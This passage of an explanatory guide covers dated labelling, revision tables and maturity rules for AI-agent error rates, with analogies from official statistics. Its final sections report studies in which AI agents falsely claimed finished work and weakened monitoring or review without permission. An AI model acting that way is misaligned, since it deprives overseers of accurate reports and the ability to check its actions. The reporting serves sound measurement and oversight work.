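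An official statistic can circulate in several versions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revised down its count of jobs for the year to March 2025. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported the reduction as 911,000 in the preliminary estimate, 862,000 in the final one and 898,000 after seasonal adjustment. Anyone quoting one of these figures has to say which it is.

### Storing labels so that old reports can be rebuilt

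The shop should add each new label as a new row with its date, and never overwrite an old one. The misplaced headphones would then have two rows for their result.

| Recorded on | Result | Reason | Labeller | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Wrong | Auditor found no returned item on 16 March | Ana | 1.1 |
| 3 April | Correct | Warehouse found the headphones on 2 April | Ben | 1.1 |

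To rebuild a report, the shop ignores every row recorded after the report's as-of date and takes the latest remaining row for each case. The headphones case has no label as of 18 March, "wrong" as of 20 March and "correct" as of 4 April. A database that kept only the latest label would return "correct" for all three dates.

The date of entry matters here, not the date of the auditor's discovery. The shop should also keep the list of eligible cases, the sampling probabilities, the growth factors and the program that produced each report, because a change in any of them can change the figure.

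Each new row needs to state why the figure changed, so that readers can distinguish late evidence from a mistake. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) keeps superseded data files available for download and marks each as a scheduled revision or a correction. One correction fixed rounding errors in its GDP tables for early 2018. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context*, two other Federal Reserve Banks archive every release of the US payroll figures, so outsiders can compare the first figures with later ones.

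### Reading a revision table

A revision table shows the figures the shop reported for each period on successive dates. In this example, each period lasts four weeks and contains 4,000 cases. The true error rate is 4% in the first period and 6% in the second.

| Cases handled | As of 12 April | As of 10 May | As of 7 June | As of 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March–5 April | 2.9% (116) | 4.0% (160) | 3.9% (157) | 3.9% (157) |
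| 6 April–3 May | – | 4.4% (174) | 6.0% (240) | 6.0% (239) |

The figures in the first row rise as late labels arrive, then fall slightly because new evidence clears three refunds. By 5 July, every case in that row is more than 90 days old, so the specification no longer allows anyone to reopen its labels.

One week after each period ended, the error rate was 2.9% for the older period and 4.4% for the newer one, an increase of about half. The 10 May column shows a smaller increase, from 4.0% to 4.4%, because the older period had had four more weeks for labels to arrive.

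Two averages summarise such a table. As BLS explains, the mean revision shows whether early figures are biased in one direction, and the mean absolute revision shows how much they typically change. The shop's figures rose by 1.1 and 1.65 points between the first and second readings, so both averages are about 1.4 points. If a year of reports showed the same pattern, the shop should correct its early figures before publishing them, rather than revise them upwards every month.

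The UK's GDP figures have little such bias, but their revisions are still large. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury (2026), in *Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy*, explain that the ONS publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP after six weeks and takes about three years to complete it. Since 2000, quarterly growth has averaged 0.4%, and the mean absolute revision has been 0.3 percentage points, with 0.5 in recessions and recoveries and 0.2 at other times. Past revisions are therefore a poor guide to accuracy when conditions change quickly, and a company should expect the same after a major release.

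### Counting by date of action or by date of report

A team can also count all the errors it recorded in a calendar week, whenever the agent made them. With a steady error rate, the shop records 40 each week: 16 from the newest cohort and 12, 6, 4 and 2 from the four before it. If the newest cohort's true rate rises to 6%, the count rises to 48. The count gives an early warning, but a weakened one because it includes errors from older cohorts. It also jumps when an auditor clears a backlog or a company searches old logs, as AI companies did in 2026.

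Florida changed how it dated deaths during a surge of COVID-19. Until 10 August 2021, the state's figures on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) assigned each death to the day officials recorded it. After that, they assigned it to the day the person died. The Miami Herald reported in *Florida changed its COVID-19 data, creating an ‘artificial decline’ in recent deaths* (2021) that the update of 30 August showed an average of 46 new deaths a day over the previous week, whereas the old method would have shown 262. The state's weekly report listed 389 deaths for the latest week, although the cumulative total had risen by 1,727.

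The Florida Department of Health (2021) called the headline false. It argued that the date of death gives the most accurate picture, that it had made clear in its reports that the data were provisional, and that it had explained the process to reporters and on Twitter. Jason Salemi, an epidemiologist whom both sides quote, agrees that counting by date of death is the most accurate method in the long run. But he told the newspaper that during a surge, recent deaths will appear to fall when counted by date of death, even while counts by date of report rise.

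The new basis was reasonable, but the department showed incomplete days beside complete ones just after an abrupt change of method. A department spokesperson said that the latest 14 days might be incomplete, but the Miami Herald found no mention of this on the department's website or in its weekly reports. Publishing both series and marking the incomplete days would have avoided most of the confusion.

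### Withhold, publish as provisional, or estimate

A team deciding on a release can treat immature periods in three ways. Suppose the shop's new version handles all 1,000 cases a week and makes errors in 6% of them, compared with 4% for the old version.

| Policy | After one week | After two weeks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold until mature | No figure | No figure | The first figure comes after five weeks, when the new version has made 100 extra errors. |
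| Publish as provisional | 2.4% | 3.3% | The new version looks better than the old one's 4.0%. |
| Publish an estimate | 6.0% (3.6% to 8.4%) | 6.0% (4.6% to 7.4%) | The estimate is wrong if labels now arrive at a different speed. |

The estimate after two weeks divides the 66 recorded errors by the cases weighted by completeness:

66 ÷ (1,000 × 0.7 + 1,000 × 0.4) = 66 ÷ 1,100 = 6.0%

Its interval excludes 4%, so the team could withdraw the new version after 40 extra errors instead of 100.

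Withholding figures until they are final is the safest policy against misreading, but it also delays the discovery of a bad agent release the longest. BLS's *Revisions to jobs numbers* gives the usual argument for publishing early: users want the earliest possible reading, and the first estimate is generally good. In 2012, the first estimates of monthly job growth averaged 142,000, and the third estimates averaged 165,000.

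North Carolina's drug overdose figures show how an estimate can fail. A death enters the official count only after someone codes its cause, and coding in the state had become unusually slow. *Understanding Overdose Data*, from the state's health department, compares three measures of the change in overdose deaths between October 2023 and October 2024.

| Measure | Change in overdose deaths |
|---|---|
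| CDC's reported count | −47.5% |
| CDC's predicted count, adjusted for delay | −45.1% |
| State's count of suspected overdoses, from medical examiners | −27% |

The adjustment barely helped because it multiplies the reported count by a factor derived from past delays. CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts* warns that the factors may not fully account for unusually long delays. Later figures suggest that the real fall was much smaller. WWAY's *New data shows record-low infant mortality, sharp drop in overdose deaths* reports that deaths fell 34%, from 4,442 in 2023 to 2,934 in 2024. These figures cover calendar years, so they don't show exactly how far off each measure was.

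Predictions can also be too high. CDC predicted 110,037 overdose deaths nationwide in 2023, and the confirmed count was 105,070, according to the data notebook *Generational Relevance of Recent Overdose Reductions* (2025). According to NCDHHS, North Carolina projected 3,213 deaths for 2024 by tripling the 1,071 recorded from January to April. The projection was about 10% above the later total because fewer people died in the following months.

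The health agencies limit the risk with fixed safeguards. NCDHHS requires at least three months of data for a projection and waits six months before using provisional death certificates. CDC publishes the share of records still under investigation. Where that share is above 1%, the provisional count may be as much as 30% too low, compared with about 5% elsewhere.

For a release decision, the shop should publish the estimate with the raw count beside it. It should withhold the estimate if labels have started arriving faster or slower, or if only a handful of errors are on record. Severe incidents are an exception, since a team deciding on a release needs to know about even one immediately.

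### Why the maturity rule comes first

Suppose managers will expand the agent's powers if its error rate is below 3.5%. With the usual delays, a true rate of 4.0% is measured as 3.4% after three weeks. If the team sees the figures before choosing when to call a cohort mature, it can pass the agent by choosing three weeks or fail it by choosing five. Even an honest team may publish a low error rate at once but ask for more checks on a high one, which biases the published rates downwards.

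The shop should therefore choose the age based on how complete older cohorts were at each age, and write it into the specification before the new cohort begins. It can still change the rule for future cohorts. In February 2022, for example, CDC shortened its publication delay from six months to four, after a comparison in which the two delays gave national predictions within 0.2% of each other.

A mature figure may still be incomplete. CDC closes its final annual file in July or August of the following year, even if some causes of death are still unknown. Because of this, the provisional count keeps growing and typically ends up about 500 deaths above the "final" one.

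### Do AI developers give these dates?

The most detailed recent example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether they could forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They had the new model reply to de-identified conversations that users had with an earlier model, then compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after release.

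The team decided in advance to measure outcomes from 7 to 21 days after the release of GPT-5.4. They revised their forecasts on 20 April 2026 and didn't look at the outcomes used to test them until the next day. They later found errors in two baselines. Correcting one of these baselines reduced the number of categories in which their method beat it from eight of nine to six. They published both results and no longer describe the corrected one as confirmatory.

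The paper also gives the dates and sizes of its samples. The GPT-5.4 sample was about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking, acting as the model judge, found that in 259 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 claimed to have completed a task or answered a question when it hadn't. The paper lists what the sample leaves out, including business accounts and conversations with attached files.

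The judge labels only the last reply in each conversation, with no follow-up time. It can identify a false claim of finished work without waiting for later events, if the log contains the evidence. But the rate can't include harm that appears only after the reply, such as a customer's loss from bad advice, so it should be read as a rate of bad behaviour rather than bad outcomes.

The period in which the agent acted still matters for such a rate. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the models' instructions during deployment may explain some of that variation.

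The same paper draws on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used the coding agent Codex, and it doesn't say when they took place. This matters less than it would in a published safety record, because the paper uses the runs mainly to test how realistically a model can imitate the responses of an agent's tools. But it also charts misbehaviour rates for these runs, and readers can't tell which weeks those rates cover.

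*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used model judges on 8,600 transcripts from its authors' own coding agents and from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. In 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent severely oversold its success, for example by declaring an incomplete task done. In 1.9%, an agent severely weakened monitoring or review without permission. The first rate is about seven times OpenAI's rate for falsely claimed work, but the two are not comparable because OpenAI's is a share of replies, and a session can contain many replies.

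These judges also assess what an agent did in a transcript. Zhang and Esposito's study of the interviewing agent comes closer to what delayed labels require, because it reports how long reviews took and excludes the incomplete newest batch from its main trends.

### When the definition changes

If the shop changes its label specification, it should label the same cases under both versions for an overlap period. It can then restate the old figures or show a break in the chart, with both values for the overlap.

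A single conversion factor may not be enough. In August 2020, Public Health England switched from counting every death of a person who had ever tested positive for COVID-19 to counting only deaths within 28 days of the first positive test. *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths* (Heneghan and Oke, 2020) reports the effect on England's figures.

| Deaths in England | Old definition | New definition | Change |
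|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 42,072 | 36,695 | −13% |
| July 2020 | 2,086 | 574 | −72% |

Reducing July's old figure by the overall 13% would have given about 1,800 deaths, three times the correct number. The old definition set no time limit between a positive test and death, so people infected in spring could still enter the count in July. Sheila Bird, a biostatistician quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020), said that deaths 29 to 60 days after a positive test had recently made up half of England's reported deaths. Counting these deaths contributed to the impression that deaths were falling more slowly in England than in Scotland.

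Public Health England's *Behind the headlines* (2020) also reported the effect of a wider definition, which counted deaths within 60 days and any later death with COVID-19 on the certificate. This definition reduced the total by only 1,668. Publishing both totals let readers see how much the count depended on the cut-off.

The shop's pilot is a small overlap of this kind. Version 1.1 added six errors among 200 cases, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 6.4 points. Labelling more cases would narrow the interval, and the shop needn't label everything twice. For the quality figure, the new rule affects only abandoned conversations, so reviewers can find those in the old logs and relabel them. The shop should also keep the original series so that customers can check figures they saved earlier, which was difficult after Zendesk changed its metric.

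Readers also need notice before the new figures appear. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury describe the timetable for the UK's 2026 GDP revisions, with articles on methods in June, estimates of the likely effects scheduled for 20 August, and the revised figures at the end of September.

### Checks for an auditor

1. Find the dates of the actions and the as-of date. If either is missing, don't rely on the newest periods.
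2. Compare periods at the same age, and check whether the number of cases grew.
3. Recalculate the rate from the counts, and find out where the unlabelled and "cannot tell" cases went.
4. Ask the company to rebuild one old report from its dated labels, then compare it with the published copy.
5. Look for revisions that nearly always go in the same direction.
6. Check whether the specification, the reviewers or the judge changed between periods, and ask for the overlap results.
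7. Confirm that the company set the maturity rule before the period began.
8. Have somebody review a random sample of cases with no recorded problem.
9. For a count of zero, ask how many runs the company searched and what share of seeded incidents it found.
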